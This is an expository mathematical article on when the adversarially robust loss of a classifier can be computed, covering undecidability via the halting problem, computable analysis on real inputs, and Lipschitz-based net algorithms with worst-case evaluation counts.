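# Assumptions that make the adversarially robust loss computable in finite time

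## The robust loss and what it means to compute it

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every input, such as "abnormal" or "normal" to a medical scan, or "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Machine learning builds classifiers from labelled examples, and the usual test is how often they label new inputs correctly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, even though it labelled the original correctly. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, reproduces the standard picture from a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, in which a classifier labels a school bus as an ostrich after a small change to the image. Such an attack, made after training has ended, is usually called an evasion attack, whereas a poisoning attack targets the training data. *When are Local Queries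 Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) takes this distinction from a survey by Biggio and Roli.

Any theory of evasion has to specify what the attacker may do. The perturbation set U(x) of an input x contains x itself and every other point that the attacker may substitute for it. For images, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives as a standard choice the set of images in which no pixel value differs from that of x by more than a small number ρ. This is a ball of radius ρ around x, with distance measured by the largest change in any one pixel. For strings of bits, the natural ball contains the strings that differ from x in at most ρ positions.

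### Two robust losses

A loss is a number assigned to a single prediction. The ordinary loss is 1 if the classifier labels x incorrectly and 0 otherwise. With a robust loss, the attacker can move x before the classifier labels it. Two versions are in use, and they differ in which label counts as correct after the move. Let h be the hypothesis (the classifier being evaluated), c the target (the function that assigns the true labels), and y = c(x) the true label of x. Labels are +1 and −1.

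- Constant-in-the-ball loss of h at x: 1 if some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y, otherwise 0.
- Exact-in-the-ball loss of h at x: 1 if some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z), otherwise 0.

The robust risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has loss 1.

Neither the exact-in-the-ball loss nor the constant-in-the-ball loss bounds the other, as an example on the number line shows. Suppose the target labels every number from 0 upwards +1 and every negative number −1. Take x = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, so the ball runs from −0.2 to 0.8 and contains the target's boundary at 0. If the hypothesis is the target itself, its exact-in-the-ball loss is 0 because the two agree everywhere. Its constant-in-the-ball loss is 1 because the attacker can move x to −0.1, where the hypothesis outputs −1, while the original label is +1. A hypothesis that outputs +1 everywhere has a constant-in-the-ball loss of 0, but an exact-in-the-ball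 loss of 1 because it is wrong at −0.1.

A target function can have a high constant-in-the-ball risk against itself. A parity function labels a bit string by whether the number of 1s in certain chosen positions is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes the label. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) points out that a parity function therefore has risk 1 against itself, under any distribution, if the attacker may flip even a single bit. The journal version (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) adds a milder case, the monotone conjunction, which answers +1 exactly when k chosen bits are all 1. On uniformly random strings, with one flip allowed, its risk against itself is (k+1)/2ᵏ. For k = 3 this is one half, because the attacker can change the label of four of the eight patterns on the chosen bits: 111 and the three with a single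 0. A classifier that always answers −1 has a risk of only one eighth, so minimising this loss would favour that classifier over the true target.

The appropriate loss depends on the data. Gourdeau contrasts two image collections. In CIFAR-10, classes such as boats and dogs are far enough apart that a small change should never alter the correct label, so the constant-in-the-ball loss is reasonable. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a little extra ink turns some threes into eights, and a classifier that still answered "three" would be wrong.

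For computation, the two losses differ mainly in the information they need. The constant-in-the-ball loss needs the hypothesis and the label y that comes with the training example. The exact-in-the-ball loss needs the target's labels at points that nobody has labelled. A learner can get those labels only through membership queries, which are requests for the target's label at a point the learner chooses.

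### The vocabulary of learning

Most of the theory uses the framework of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives independent labelled examples from an unknown distribution. Whatever the distribution, it must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose risk is within ε of the lowest risk achievable in a fixed class of functions. The realizable setting assumes that some function in the class has zero risk, so the learner's hypothesis must have risk at most ε. The agnostic setting drops this assumption. A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper learner may output any function. Robust PAC learning replaces the ordinary loss with a robust loss and keeps the rest of the framework.

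"Realizable" then has two meanings, which Gourdeau distinguishes. With the exact-in-the-ball loss, it means that the target belongs to the class. With the constant-in-the-ball loss, it means that some function in the class has zero robust risk, which is a much stronger condition, as the parity example shows.

The number of examples needed to learn under the constant-in-the-ball loss is well understood. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a number proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε suffices in the realizable setting for every choice of perturbation sets. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of points that its functions can label in every possible way. Ordinary PAC learning needs the same number up to a constant factor. Their learner repeatedly calls a black-box procedure for robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM), which picks from the class a function with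 the smallest total robust loss on a given sample. The obvious way to build such a procedure starts by evaluating the robust loss of a hypothesis at a training point, and whether any program can do that is a separate question.

### Decidable and semidecidable

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program halts on every input and gives the right answer. It is semidecidable if some program never gives a wrong answer and halts on every input whose answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. Older texts call these two properties "recursive" and "recursively enumerable".

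The robust loss illustrates the gap. Suppose that inputs are lists of n rational numbers, and that the hypothesis is a program that always halts with a label. Take the constant-in-the-ball loss, with a perturbation set whose members a program can list one after another. A search program can run the hypothesis on each point in turn and stop at the first wrong label. If the loss is 1, the search reaches a mislabelled point after finitely many steps. If the loss is 0, the search runs forever, and at no stage does it rule out a mislabelled point later in the list. "The loss is 1" is therefore semidecidable. Gourdeau and colleagues state in their 2019 paper that it is not decidable in general over the rationals. Over the real numbers, a search of this form is impossible because no list contains all the points of a ball.

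Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) formalize the question in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*. For inputs that a program can list, they call the robust loss "computably evaluable" on a class if a single program takes any hypothesis in the class, any point and any label, and always halts with the correct 0 or 1. The ordinary loss meets this definition whenever the hypotheses are computable, because a program can run h on x and compare the two labels, but the robust loss may not. They also recommend requiring that a program can decide, for any pair x and z, whether z belongs to the attacker's set U(x). Without this condition, learning can become impossible for a reason that has little to do with the classifier.

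### What the algorithm receives

Whether a program can compute the loss of h depends on the form in which the program receives h, and three forms matter here.

With black-box access, the algorithm submits points and gets back either labels or scores. A score function f returns a real number whose sign is the label, so scores of 4.1 and 0.002 both mean +1. With access to the program text, the algorithm can analyse the source code of h as well as run it. In the remaining case, the algorithm has a formula whose form is fixed in advance, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, and only the numbers in the formula vary.

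In the number line example, let x = 0.3, ρ = 0.5 and the true label be +1. An algorithm with black-box access to labels may test a million points between −0.2 and 0.8 and get +1 each time, yet a short stretch of −1 could still lie between two neighbouring test points. If the algorithm also knows that h outputs +1 exactly from some threshold t upwards, and knows the value of t, it can compute the constant-in-the-ball loss with one comparison, because the loss is 0 if t is at most −0.2 and 1 otherwise. The ball contains infinitely many points in both cases, so the difficulty cannot come only from the size of the ball.

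A program for h fixes everything about h, but it is much less useful than a formula for deciding h's properties. *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) reviews a classical theorem about functions whose programs always halt, proved by Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield and also by Ceitin. By this theorem, a machine that decides a property of such functions from their programs can do no better than run the programs and look at the outputs. However, Friedberg found properties in 1958 that a machine can semidecide from the program text but not from the outputs alone. Hoyrup and Rojas identify the extra information in the text as an upper bound on the length of the function's shortest program. The decidability theorem concerns machines that must handle every program that always halts, so it does not apply in the same way to a narrow family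 of programs, such as formulas of a known form.

### The finite case, and what "finite time" leaves out

If inputs are strings of n bits, the perturbation set is finite and the difficulty disappears. The number of strings within ρ flips of x is

1 + n + n(n−1)/2 + … ,

with one term for each number of flips from 0 to ρ. For n = 20 and ρ = 2 this gives 1 + 20 + 190 = 211. A program evaluates h at 211 points, compares each answer with y, and has the constant-in-the-ball loss. Black-box access to labels is enough. For the exact-in-the-ball loss the program also needs the target's label at the same 211 points, hence up to 211 membership queries. Gourdeau and colleagues draw the same line in 2019: on a finite input space the exact-in-the-ball loss is computable given membership queries, and the constant-in-the-ball loss is computable without them.

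A computable loss can still be infeasible to compute in practice. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 10, there are about 2.7 × 10²³ strings to check, which would take more than eight million years at a billion checks a second. A computation takes finite time if it always ends. It takes polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size, which theorists usually treat as feasible. The number of strings grows roughly like n to the power ρ, which is polynomial in n for any fixed ρ but not if ρ can grow with n.

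Whether a method faster than brute force exists depends on the form of the hypothesis. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies whether at most k bit flips can change a classifier's answer. When the classifier labels x correctly, this is the constant-in-the-ball loss with ρ = k. The paper shows that the question can be answered in polynomial time for a perceptron, which takes the sign of a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant. Each flip shifts the sum by a known amount, so it is enough to test the k flips that push it furthest towards the other label. Polynomial time also suffices for decision trees. For neural networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero, the question is NP-complete. A proposed set of flips is easy to check, but a polynomial-time method for finding one would yield polynomial-time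 methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. All of these cases are still decidable, because one can try every set of at most k flips.

### The remark of 2019

The idea that extra assumptions could make the robust loss computable on an infinite input space comes from a short passage in the 2019 paper by Gourdeau and colleagues. Bubeck and colleagues had shown the year before that minimising the robust loss on a sample of polynomial size is enough for robust learning. Gourdeau and colleagues objected that on real-valued inputs nobody can carry out this minimisation as it stands, because finding "some z in the ball" requires a search over the reals. Membership queries do not obviously help, since there would be infinitely many to make. They added that it may be possible to evaluate the loss under strong assumptions of inductive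 bias, though this "would have to be handled on a case by case basis", and gave Lipschitz continuity and a large margin as examples of properties that could make the exact-in-the-ball loss computable in finite time.

Inductive bias here means an assumption, made before any data arrive, about which targets and hypotheses are possible, such as that the boundary is a straight line. Lipschitz continuity limits how fast a function may change between nearby inputs, so its value at one point gives information about a whole neighbourhood. A large margin means, roughly, that the inputs of interest lie well away from the boundary between the labels. The Lipschitz limit has to be read as applying to a score function behind the labels, because a function that takes only the values +1 and −1 and has such a limit must be constant throughout a ball in real space, which would make the assumption trivial.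 The passage refers to properties of both the target and the hypothesis because the exact-in-the-ball loss involves both functions.

The remark comes without a theorem, an algorithm or a statement of how large a margin has to be. The 2021 version repeats it almost word for word. The remark concerns only whether the loss can be computed in finite time, not how fast.

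## Why no general algorithm evaluates the robust loss

When perturbation sets are infinite, no single program computes the robust loss of every hypothesis. The proof depends on whether the program receives the hypothesis through answers to queries, as program text, or as a program that reads approximations of real-valued inputs. Each proof relies on a premise that a suitable assumption about the hypothesis can rule out.

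### Black-box access

Suppose that an algorithm can only submit points to a hypothesis h and read the labels. Let x be a point with true label +1 and an infinite perturbation set U(x), and let h output +1 everywhere. The robust loss of h at x is 0, so a correct algorithm must output 0 after submitting finitely many points. Since U(x) is infinite, it contains a point p that the algorithm did not submit. Let h′ output −1 at p and +1 everywhere else. On h′ the algorithm starts with the same point and gets the same answer, so it submits the same second point, and so on. It never submits p, so it outputs 0 again, although the robust loss of h′ at x is 1.

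Choosing the points at random does not help much. Suppose the algorithm makes at most 1,000 random queries on the constant hypothesis. It then queries at most 1,000 of any million points in U(x), so at least one of those points has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being queried. If a hypothesis is wrong only at that point, the algorithm has at least a 99.9% chance of missing the error. The same argument with a larger set of points brings this chance arbitrarily close to 100%.

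The argument still holds when the algorithm gets scores, which carry more information than labels, even if the score function is continuous. Suppose the ball is the interval from −1 to 1, and the algorithm tests the 201 points −1, −0.99, −0.98 and so on up to 1, getting a score of 1 each time. A function that equals 1 outside the interval from 0 to 0.01, and inside it falls linearly to −1 at 0.005 and rises linearly back to 1, produces the same 201 scores, and its loss is 1. The dip has a slope of 400, and it would have to be steeper to fit between more closely spaced test points. The argument assumes that the values at tested points don't limit the values between them. A known Lipschitz constant rules out this assumption because it caps the slope.

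Restricting the class of hypotheses can also make the robust loss computable. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies a third party who must certify a classifier's robustness from label queries alone. It identifies classes of hypotheses and perturbations for which finitely many queries suffice, and simple classes for which no fixed number is enough. For example, suppose h labels points on the number line, outputting +1 from some unknown threshold upwards. If the true label is +1, a single query at the lowest point of the ball settles the loss, because a +1 there implies +1 at every higher point. But if h outputs −1 on some unknown interval and +1 elsewhere, no fixed number of queries suffices. Both classes are easy to learn in the ordinary sense, because their VC dimensions are only 1 and 2.

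An attacker with black-box access has a related but easier task because it only needs to find mislabelled points, not confirm that there are none. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats black-box access and full knowledge of the classifier as two ends of a spectrum measured by the number of queries. The attacker reaches full knowledge only as the number of queries goes to infinity.

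### Program text on rational inputs

The argument about p fails if the algorithm can read source code, because the code of h′ differs from the code of the constant hypothesis. But the loss is still undecidable on rational inputs, as Gourdeau and colleagues claim, and a reduction from the halting problem proves this.

The halting problem is to decide, from a program's text and input, whether the program ever halts. If a program H always decided this correctly, we could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program P and checks whether P halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if P halts, and halts if P does not. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

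For this construction, write the labels as 1 and 0. Let T be any machine, meaning a program together with its input, and define a hypothesis on the rational numbers:

h_T(z) = 1 if z = 1/(k+1) for some whole number k ≥ 0 and T halts after exactly k steps; otherwise h_T(z) = 0.

To compute h_T(z), a program reduces z to lowest terms. If z does not have the form 1/(k+1), the program outputs 0. Otherwise, it runs T for k steps and checks whether T halts at exactly step k. The simulation has a fixed length, so h_T always halts, whether or not T does. Producing the text of h_T from the text of T is routine.

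Take x = 0 with the label 0, and let the perturbation set be the ball of radius 1, which contains every number of the form 1/(k+1). If T halts after 5 steps, then h_T(1/6) = 1 and the constant-in-the-ball loss is 1. If T never halts, h_T is 0 everywhere and the loss is 0. A program that computed the loss from the text of h_T would therefore solve the halting problem. The exact-in-the-ball loss is the same as the constant-in-the-ball loss when the target is 0 everywhere, so it is also undecidable, even for an algorithm with complete knowledge of the target.

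The construction works for a ball of any rational radius ρ, however small, with the special points at ρ/(k+1). It also works with mislabelled intervals, so it doesn't depend on single points that would hardly matter in practice. Let the hypothesis output 1 for every z above 1/(k+2) and up to 1/(k+1) whenever T halts after exactly k steps. If T halts after 5 steps, the mislabelled interval has length 1/6 − 1/7 = 1/42, and computing the loss would still determine whether T halts. The difficulty remains because the interval can be arbitrarily short, with no lower limit known in advance. If every mislabelled interval had at least some known length w, checking finitely many points, spaced less than w apart across the ball, would be enough to compute the loss.

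The undecidability result depends on allowing a hypothesis to contain an arbitrary computation. The hypotheses h_T share the same few lines of code and differ only in T, yet the loss is undecidable on them. Restricting the form of a hypothesis therefore helps only if the form leaves no place for an arbitrary program. A neural network with explicit weights has such a form, and the issue then is how much computation a question about it requires. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) ranks questions about such networks in a complexity hierarchy. Whether every input in a region has a successful perturbation lies on the second level, one above the question of robustness at a single input.

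### Real inputs and continuity

A program cannot read a whole real number, which may have infinitely many digits. In computable analysis, the theory of computation on real numbers, the program reads approximations instead. The nth approximation is a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the input x. A program computes a classifier if it outputs the classifier's label for every x, whichever valid sequence of approximations it receives.

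It follows that every computable function is continuous. When a program halts with a label for an input x, it has read only finitely many approximations of x, say the first 20. All numbers close enough to x fit the same 20 approximations, so the program must give them the same label. Take the earlier classifier that outputs +1 from 0 upwards and −1 below. If the input is 0, all the approximations may be 0. Suppose the program outputs +1 after reading 20 of them. The number −2⁻²¹ fits the same 20 approximations, so the program would wrongly label it +1. So no program computes this classifier at every real number.

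*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh et al., 2022) proves in general that a classifier with finitely many labels on a box of real inputs is continuous only if it is constant. The proof uses the fact that a box is connected, meaning it cannot be divided into two or more disjoint, non-empty open sets. If the classifier is continuous, the points with any given label form an open set, so only one label can occur.

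Repeated halving is a more concrete way to show that a continuous classifier must be constant. Suppose the classifier gives different labels to two points. We can halve the line segment between them, keep a half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. The segments shrink to a point q. By continuity, all points close enough to q have the same label as q. But the segments eventually contain only such points, which contradicts their ends having different labels.

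Every total computable classifier on a connected space is therefore constant, and its robust loss is trivial. No program can evaluate a non-constant classifier at every input on such a space, so the difficulty arises even without considering robustness.

The problem does not arise when gaps in the input space separate the classes. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a domain with two classes, the numbers between 0 and 1 and the numbers between 2 and 3. A program can label any input by comparing it with 1.5. But if the domain also includes everything in between, and the classifier must answer "neither" there, no program can compute it, because "neither" is one more label and the argument about connected spaces applies to it as well. Nor can a separate program flag exactly those inputs that an approximate classifier gets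 wrong, because a computable flag on a connected space would have to give the same answer everywhere.

### From labels to scores

A typical classifier introduces the sudden jump between labels only at its last step. Zhou and colleagues describe a common design in which a network computes one real-valued score for each class and a final operation picks the class with the highest score. The scores change continuously with the input, and a program can approximate them. Boche and colleagues trace the failure of computability to this final step from the network's output to the class.

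The rest of the theory therefore uses score functions. With two labels and a score function f, the constant-in-the-ball loss depends on the worst-case score, the minimum of y·f(z) over the perturbation set. If this minimum is positive, no allowed perturbation changes the label and the loss is 0. If it is negative, some perturbation does and the loss is 1. An algorithm that can approximate the minimum to any accuracy will eventually establish its sign, unless the minimum is exactly zero. This approach drops the requirement that every real input, including those on the boundary, have a definite label. With more than two classes, Zhou and colleagues use the differences between the winning score and each of the others. The input keeps its label as long as all the differences stay positive.

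Zhou and colleagues also show how to keep labels by allowing several at once. Their framework comes from domain theory, a branch of mathematics that orders objects by how much information they carry. A small set of possible inputs carries more information than a larger set that contains it. For any classifier, the framework has a map from each closed set of inputs to the set of labels that can result. This map may be fragile, meaning that the slightest enlargement of the input set adds a label. They prove that the map always has a tightest robust approximation, the most informative map that avoids this fragility and never omits a possible label.

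Zhou and colleagues prove that every robust approximation of a non-constant classifier must output more than one label somewhere. The tightest one does so only on the boundaries between classes, which usually have zero volume. For example, if a classifier outputs c₁ up to and including 0 and c₂ above 0, its tightest approximation outputs {c₁} below 0, {c₂} above 0 and {c₁, c₂} at 0. Whether a program can compute the tightest approximation is an open problem in general, so practical methods use a looser one that is ambiguous on a wider strip around the boundaries.

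### Classifiers that may give no answer

Another option is to let the classifier run forever on some inputs. *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning* (Crook, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) defines a classifier as a continuous procedure that either outputs one of finitely many labels or never halts. A separating plane fits this definition. The program uses better and better approximations of a point until they show which side of the plane it lies on, so it runs forever only if the point is exactly on the plane. A neural network also fits if the procedure outputs a class once that class's score exceeds a fixed threshold of at least one half.

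The central result of Crook and colleagues concerns an operation that takes a point x, a radius r and a classifier f, and checks whether f is constant near x. It has three possible outcomes:

- The operation answers 1 if f gives the same label to every point at a distance of at most r from x.
- It answers 0 if two points at a distance of less than r from x get different labels.
- It never halts in the remaining cases, where f leaves some point of the ball unlabelled without any conflict between labels, or where a conflicting label appears only at a distance of exactly r.

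They prove that this operation is computable for every classifier of the kind they consider on a broad class of spaces, including lists of n real numbers with the usual distance. A related operation tests whether every point in a region gets a specified label. If the region is the ball around x and the label is the true label of x, an answer of 1 means that the constant-in-the-ball loss is 0.

The algorithm runs two searches in parallel. One checks more and more points for a conflicting label. The other tries to confirm that there is none, using compactness. A set is compact if, whenever open sets cover it, finitely many of them already do. When f labels a point, it gives the same label to a small neighbourhood of that point. If f gives every point of the ball the same label, these neighbourhoods cover the ball. Finitely many of them are then enough, and the search eventually finds a finite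 cover.

A program can confirm a loss of 0 on real inputs, as long as f labels every point of the closed ball, but the hypotheses h_T prove that this is impossible in general on exact fractions. The two results are compatible because the input 0 is harder to label from approximations. Given exact fractions, a program for the stretched version of h_T can recognise 0 and output 0 at once. If it reads only approximations, it can never rule out that the input is a tiny positive number, so before outputting a label it would have to establish that T does not halt at some very late step. If T never halts, the program leaves the input 0 unlabelled, and the operation of Crook and colleagues gives no answer either.

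In the later version of their paper, Crook and colleagues call their conditions on the space necessary and say that computability will generally fail without them, but they leave counterexamples to future work. The halting problem gives a counterexample when balls need not be compact. Take a space made up of a centre and infinitely many points p₀, p₁, p₂, …, all at distance 1 from one another. Label the centre 0, and label pₖ 1 if T halts after exactly k steps and 0 otherwise. The ball of radius 2 around the centre contains all the points, and every point has a label, so the operation would have to decide whether T halts, answering 1 if it never does and 0 if it does.

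Crook and colleagues can also compute the largest radius within which the label of x stays the same. The result requires that x has a label, that some other label occurs somewhere, and that no shell around x consists entirely of unlabelled points. One search then produces increasing lower bounds on the radius, another produces decreasing upper bounds, and both converge to the radius. For example, if a classifier outputs +1 above 0, −1 below 0 and nothing at 0, the radius for x = 0.3 is 0.3. With a perturbation budget of ρ = 0.5, bounds of 0.2 and 0.4 on the radius are enough to show that an adversarial example exists. With ρ = 0.3, no approximation of the radius can settle whether one exists. A program can therefore compute the radius to any accuracy and still be unable to decide whether it exceeds ρ. Crook and colleagues do not intend their algorithms for implementation and make no claim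 about running time.

These impossibility results may not apply to real computers, which store numbers with a fixed number of bits and so make every perturbation set finite. Boche and colleagues prove that every classifier on a bounded set of integer inputs is computable. But checking a finite perturbation set point by point is usually far too slow, so a usable method still needs assumptions that let it check many points at once.

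## Lipschitz continuity: covering the ball with finitely many evaluations

A known Lipschitz constant limits how far a function can dip between queried points. The 2019 remark by Gourdeau and colleagues gives no algorithm for computing the constant-in-the-ball loss, but one follows from a short inequality.

A score function f has Lipschitz constant L on the ball if

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′ in the ball,

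where ‖z − z′‖ is the distance that also defines the ball. If L satisfies this condition, so does every larger number, so an algorithm needs only an upper bound on the smallest possible constant. Let m be the worst-case score, the minimum of y·f(z) over the closed ball of radius ρ around x, so that the loss is 0 if m is positive and 1 if m is negative. The minimum exists because a continuous function on a closed ball in n-dimensional real space attains its lowest value.

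### What one evaluation settles

No point of the ball is further than ρ from x, so the score can fall by at most Lρ between x and any other point. This gives a certificate that costs a single evaluation:

If y·f(x) > Lρ, the loss at x is 0.

The certificate is sound: it never certifies a loss of 0 when the loss is 1. It needs the same number of evaluations in two dimensions as in a thousand. But it fails to certify many robust points. Suppose that inputs are numbers, x = 0, y = +1, ρ = 0.1 and f(z) = 0.3 + 2.5z, and that an algorithm can query f and has the upper bound L = 5 on its Lipschitz constant. The worst-case score is 0.05, at z = −0.1, so the loss is 0. But the score at x is 0.3, which is less than Lρ = 0.5, so the certificate fails.

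In this case the bound on L is too loose. The exact slope of 2.5 would have been enough, since 0.3 exceeds 0.25. But a tight constant doesn't always help. The smallest Lipschitz constant of f(z) = 0.3 + 5|z| is 5, and the certificate still fails even though the score only rises as z moves away from x, because L limits the size of a change but not its direction.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, credit this kind of guarantee to a 2018 paper by Tsuzuku and colleagues and state it for classifiers with several classes. Their margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a perturbation of size ε can move each score by at most Kε, it can shrink the difference between two scores by up to 2Kε, so the guarantee requires a margin above 2Kε. The paper gives the threshold as Kε/2, which is too small. For example,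 if two classes have scores Kz and −Kz, the margin at z = 0.5ε is Kε, twice the paper's threshold, yet moving z down by 0.6ε makes the second class win.

When the certificate fails, we know only that the score is positive within a distance of y·f(x)/L from x. In the first example that distance is 0.06. Evaluating the score at more points can cover the rest of the ball.

### The net inequality

A net of radius τ is a finite set of points in the ball such that every point of the ball lies within τ of one of them. In the maximum norm, which measures distance by the largest change in any one coordinate, the ball is a cube with sides of length 2ρ. Cutting each side into k equal parts divides the cube into kⁿ smaller cubes, whose centres form a net of radius ρ/k.

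Nets exist in every other norm too. We can build one by picking points of the ball one after another, each more than τ away from all earlier ones, until no such point remains. The chosen points form a net, because any point of the ball more than τ away from all of them could still be added. The balls of radius τ/2 around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius ρ + τ/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 2ρ/τ)ⁿ chosen points.

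Let s be the smallest value of y·f on a net of radius τ. Then

m ≤ s ≤ m + Lτ.

The left inequality holds because the net is part of the ball. For the right inequality, let z* be a point in the ball where y·f takes its minimum m. Some net point p lies within τ of z*, so s ≤ y·f(p) ≤ m + Lτ.

This proof uses the Lipschitz condition only between z* and one net point, so it is enough that the score rises no faster than rate L as one moves away from a single worst point. Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020) assume the corresponding condition for maximisation in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*. They point out that a function can satisfy it and still be discontinuous everywhere except at its maximiser.

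### Refining the net until the answer is certain

The net inequality turns into an algorithm:

1. Start with τ = ρ. The centre x alone is a net of this radius.
2. Evaluate f on a net of radius τ and let s be the smallest value of y·f.
3. If s < 0, output 1. If s > Lτ, output 0.
4. Otherwise halve τ and go back to step 2.

Both answers are correct. If s is negative, f mislabels a net point, so that point is an adversarial example. If s exceeds Lτ, then m ≥ s − Lτ > 0, so f labels every point of the ball correctly. In the first round, this second test is the one-evaluation certificate.

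The algorithm halts on every input except a tie, where m is exactly zero. If m is positive, s is at least m, so the algorithm outputs 0 at the latest when Lτ falls below m. If m is negative, s is at most m + Lτ, so it outputs 1 at the latest when Lτ falls below |m|. If m is zero, s always lies between 0 and Lτ, so neither test succeeds and the algorithm runs forever.

After k halvings, τ equals ρ/2ᵏ. The algorithm needs at most the smallest k for which 2ᵏ > Lρ/|m|, so the number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of Lρ/|m|. For f(z) = 0.3 + 2.5z with L = 5 and ρ = 0.1, the ratio Lρ/|m| is 10 and the bound is 4 halvings. The algorithm finishes after 3:

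| Net radius τ | Net points | Smallest score s | Lτ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.175 | 0.25 | undecided |
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.1125 | 0.125 | undecided |
| 0.0125 | 8 | 0.08125 | 0.0625 | loss is 0 |

If the function is 0.2 + 2.5z instead, the worst-case score is −0.05, and the algorithm finds a negative score at z = −0.0875 in the same round. If the function is 0.25 + 2.5z, the worst-case score is zero. The smallest score on the net is then 2.5τ, half of Lτ, in every round, so the algorithm never halts.

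The algorithm needs neither m nor a lower bound on |m| in advance. It stops early unless the worst-case score is close to zero. Starting from coarse nets adds little computation, because in the maximum norm all the earlier nets together contain fewer points than the last one.

Step 3 compares real numbers, but a program may only be able to compute f(z) to a certain accuracy. Suppose each evaluation is off by at most Lτ/2. The program can then output 0 when the smallest approximate score exceeds 1.5Lτ and 1 when it is below −0.5Lτ. Both answers are still correct, and one of the two conditions holds once |m| exceeds 2Lτ, so rounding adds at most one halving to the bound. Bouttier and colleagues also allow an error of up to a known size in every evaluation, even if an adversary chooses the errors.

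### How many evaluations the worst case requires

Few halvings are needed, but the number of points is large because each halving multiplies the size of the net by 2ⁿ in the maximum norm. The following example illustrates this growth with figures calculated directly from the inequalities above, not taken from a publication.

Let L = 5 and ρ = 0.1, and assume that the worst-case score m is either at least γ = 0.05 or at most −0.05. Under this gap condition, a single net of radius τ < 2γ/L = 0.02 is enough. If m ≥ γ, then s ≥ γ. If m ≤ −γ, then s ≤ −γ + Lτ < γ. So an algorithm can evaluate f on this net and output 0 exactly when s ≥ 0.05.

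In the maximum norm, k points per axis give a covering radius of 0.1/k. Five points per axis give exactly 0.02, which is just too large, and six give about 0.0167, which is small enough. In two dimensions, six points per axis make 36 points in total.

To find out whether a cleverer choice of points could manage with far fewer, suppose that the true label is +1 and that every query returns a score of 0.05. The constant function with this score has loss 0. Now let the score fall in the shape of a cone around some centre c:

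f(z) = γ − max(0, 2γ − L‖z − c‖).

This function has Lipschitz constant L. It equals −γ at c, so its loss is 1 if c lies in the ball, and it equals γ at every point whose distance from c is 0.02 or more. An algorithm that never queries a point less than 0.02 from c sees the same values as it would for the constant function γ, so it must be wrong about the loss of one of the two functions.

In the maximum norm, each dip occupies a square with sides of length 0.04. Five such squares fit side by side along a length of 0.2, so the two-dimensional ball has room for 25 non-overlapping dips. With 24 queries, at least one dip contains no queried point. Any correct algorithm therefore needs at least 25 evaluations in the worst case.

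The bound improves further if dips may extend past the edge of the ball, since only their centres have to lie inside it. Centres at −0.1, −0.06, −0.02, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 on each axis give 36 dips without overlap. So any method needs at least 36 evaluations in the worst case, and the simple grid needs exactly that many. For any L, ρ and γ, the same argument gives the exact number in n dimensions as (⌊Lρ/(2γ)⌋ + 1)ⁿ.

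Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves a closely related bound for minimising a function on an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. If the function is Lipschitz with constant L in the maximum norm, finding a value within ε of the minimum takes at least (L/2ε)ⁿ evaluations. His proof uses a "resisting oracle", which returns 0 for every query, and he chooses a bad function only after the method has stopped. He concludes that a uniform grid is optimal in the worst case. Rescaling the ball above to sides of length 1 makes L equal to 1. Setting ε to 0.1, the depth of a dip, then gives 5ⁿ, which matches the count for dips that fit inside the ball.

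MNIST images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With the same L, ρ and γ, the dips inside the ball require at least about 10⁵⁴⁸ evaluations, and the grid with six points per axis requires about 10⁶¹⁰. No physical computer could finish this computation, even though it is finite.

The exponent is the number of coordinates the attacker may change, which can be much smaller than the number in the input. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies attackers who may change a few pixels by any amount. Its method runs a grid search over every choice of t pixels. The paper cites Lipschitz continuity as the reason that the grid reaches the global minimum, though a grid of radius τ reaches it only to within Lτ.

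For pixel values between 0 and 1 and the same L and γ, covering one pixel's range with a radius below 0.02 takes 26 points. Checking an attacker who can change one pixel out of 784 therefore takes 784 × 26 = 20,384 evaluations. If the attacker can change two pixels, there are 306,936 pairs with 676 points each, or about 207 million evaluations, which is still feasible for a small network.

### Spending evaluations where the score is low

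If y·f(p) = v is positive, no wrong label occurs within a distance of less than v/L from p, so a higher score rules out wrong labels in a larger region. A uniform net does not use this, because its points are spaced the same way throughout the ball. An algorithm can use it by dividing the ball into cells and splitting a cell only if the score at its centre does not rule out wrong labels in the whole cell.

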